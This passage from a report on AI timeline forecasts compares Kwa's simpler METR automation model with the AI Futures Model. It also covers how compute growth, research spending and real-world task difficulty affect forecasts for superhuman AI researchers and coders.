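In February, Kwa described a simpler model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, which multiplies each researcher's productivity by 1/(1 − f). If AI can do half the tasks, each researcher is twice as productive.

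The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)ᵛ)

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa assumes that f, the share of tasks AI can do, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation then takes between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or 5.7 at the middle value of 1/v.

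Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while methods improve fivefold a year at first. At the combined rate of 13-fold a year, an increase of 5.7 orders of magnitude takes about five years. His full model includes the later slowdown in compute and AI's help with research, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

He chose cautious assumptions. In his model, for example, AI never automates every task, and doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for those that still need a person. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless companies deliberately slow down, or growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find neither a better design nor anything new to scale.

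Kwa mainly criticized how the AI Futures Model originally used time horizons. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. He found that changing this parameter could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

For example, if the first doubling takes seven months and every later one takes just as long, ten doublings take 70 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 46 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 112. Past horizons are too noisy to rule out any of these patterns. The AI Futures Project recognized this weakness in August, which was one reason it turned to uplift and revenue.

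### How much of the disagreement is about compute

Forecasters disagree more about what compute will achieve than about how fast it will grow. The following estimates use Kwa's 5.7 orders of magnitude and leave out the later slowdown and AI's help with research. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the time needed falls from 5.1 years to 4.2. Changing 1/v from one end of Kwa's range to the other raises the time needed from 2.7 years to 7.5. The dispute over v is about how much real research AI can take over at a given level of effective compute, and a larger budget would not settle it.

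Two disputes are more directly about compute. One is whether spending will slow around 2028, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed. The other is how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

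software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the labor and nothing else changes, progress is 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast, and AI labor alone accounts for 46% of the gain. Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share is also below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

Anthropic's accounts give Naam's argument some support, because the company's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but research compute also includes compute used for experiments.

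If AI accounts for half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.45-fold rather than 1.7-fold. This smaller effect would weaken the case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and make the pace of research more sensitive to funding. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

### How much is about real work

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. For example, if the others expected them in spring 2028, three years after the April 2025 forecast, FutureSearch would expect them in spring 2034. In its October 2025 review, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was asked what was holding coding agents back and answered,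 "Actually making it work." Agents could struggle with real jobs even if compute keeps growing on trend.

The choice of task can change a forecast as much as several years of spending can. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its forecast for the 90% horizon on the same tasks was closer to hours or days. A reader who saw only the 50% figure could think that AI had already passed Lifland's ten-year horizon for a superhuman coder.

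The table uses Naam's comparison to show how long agents would take to close the gap with real work at three rates of growth. It covers his 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 3.3-fold gap that remains after the full correction for experts' speed. The slowest rate is the rough estimate of growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon between March and October 2026.

| Gap to close | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 19 months |
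|---|---|---|---|
| 33-fold | 1.5 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| 3.3-fold | 6 months | 1 year | 2.7 years |

A six-month gap would hardly change a forecast for 2027, but an eight-year gap would move Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates well into the 2030s. The 19-month figure is the least reliable of the three.

More hardware would help much less if that slow trend is real. With the elasticity of 0.454, ten times the effective compute would raise OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks from 16 minutes to about 45. With the elasticity of 0.15 that OpenAI's figures imply, the horizon would reach only 23 minutes.
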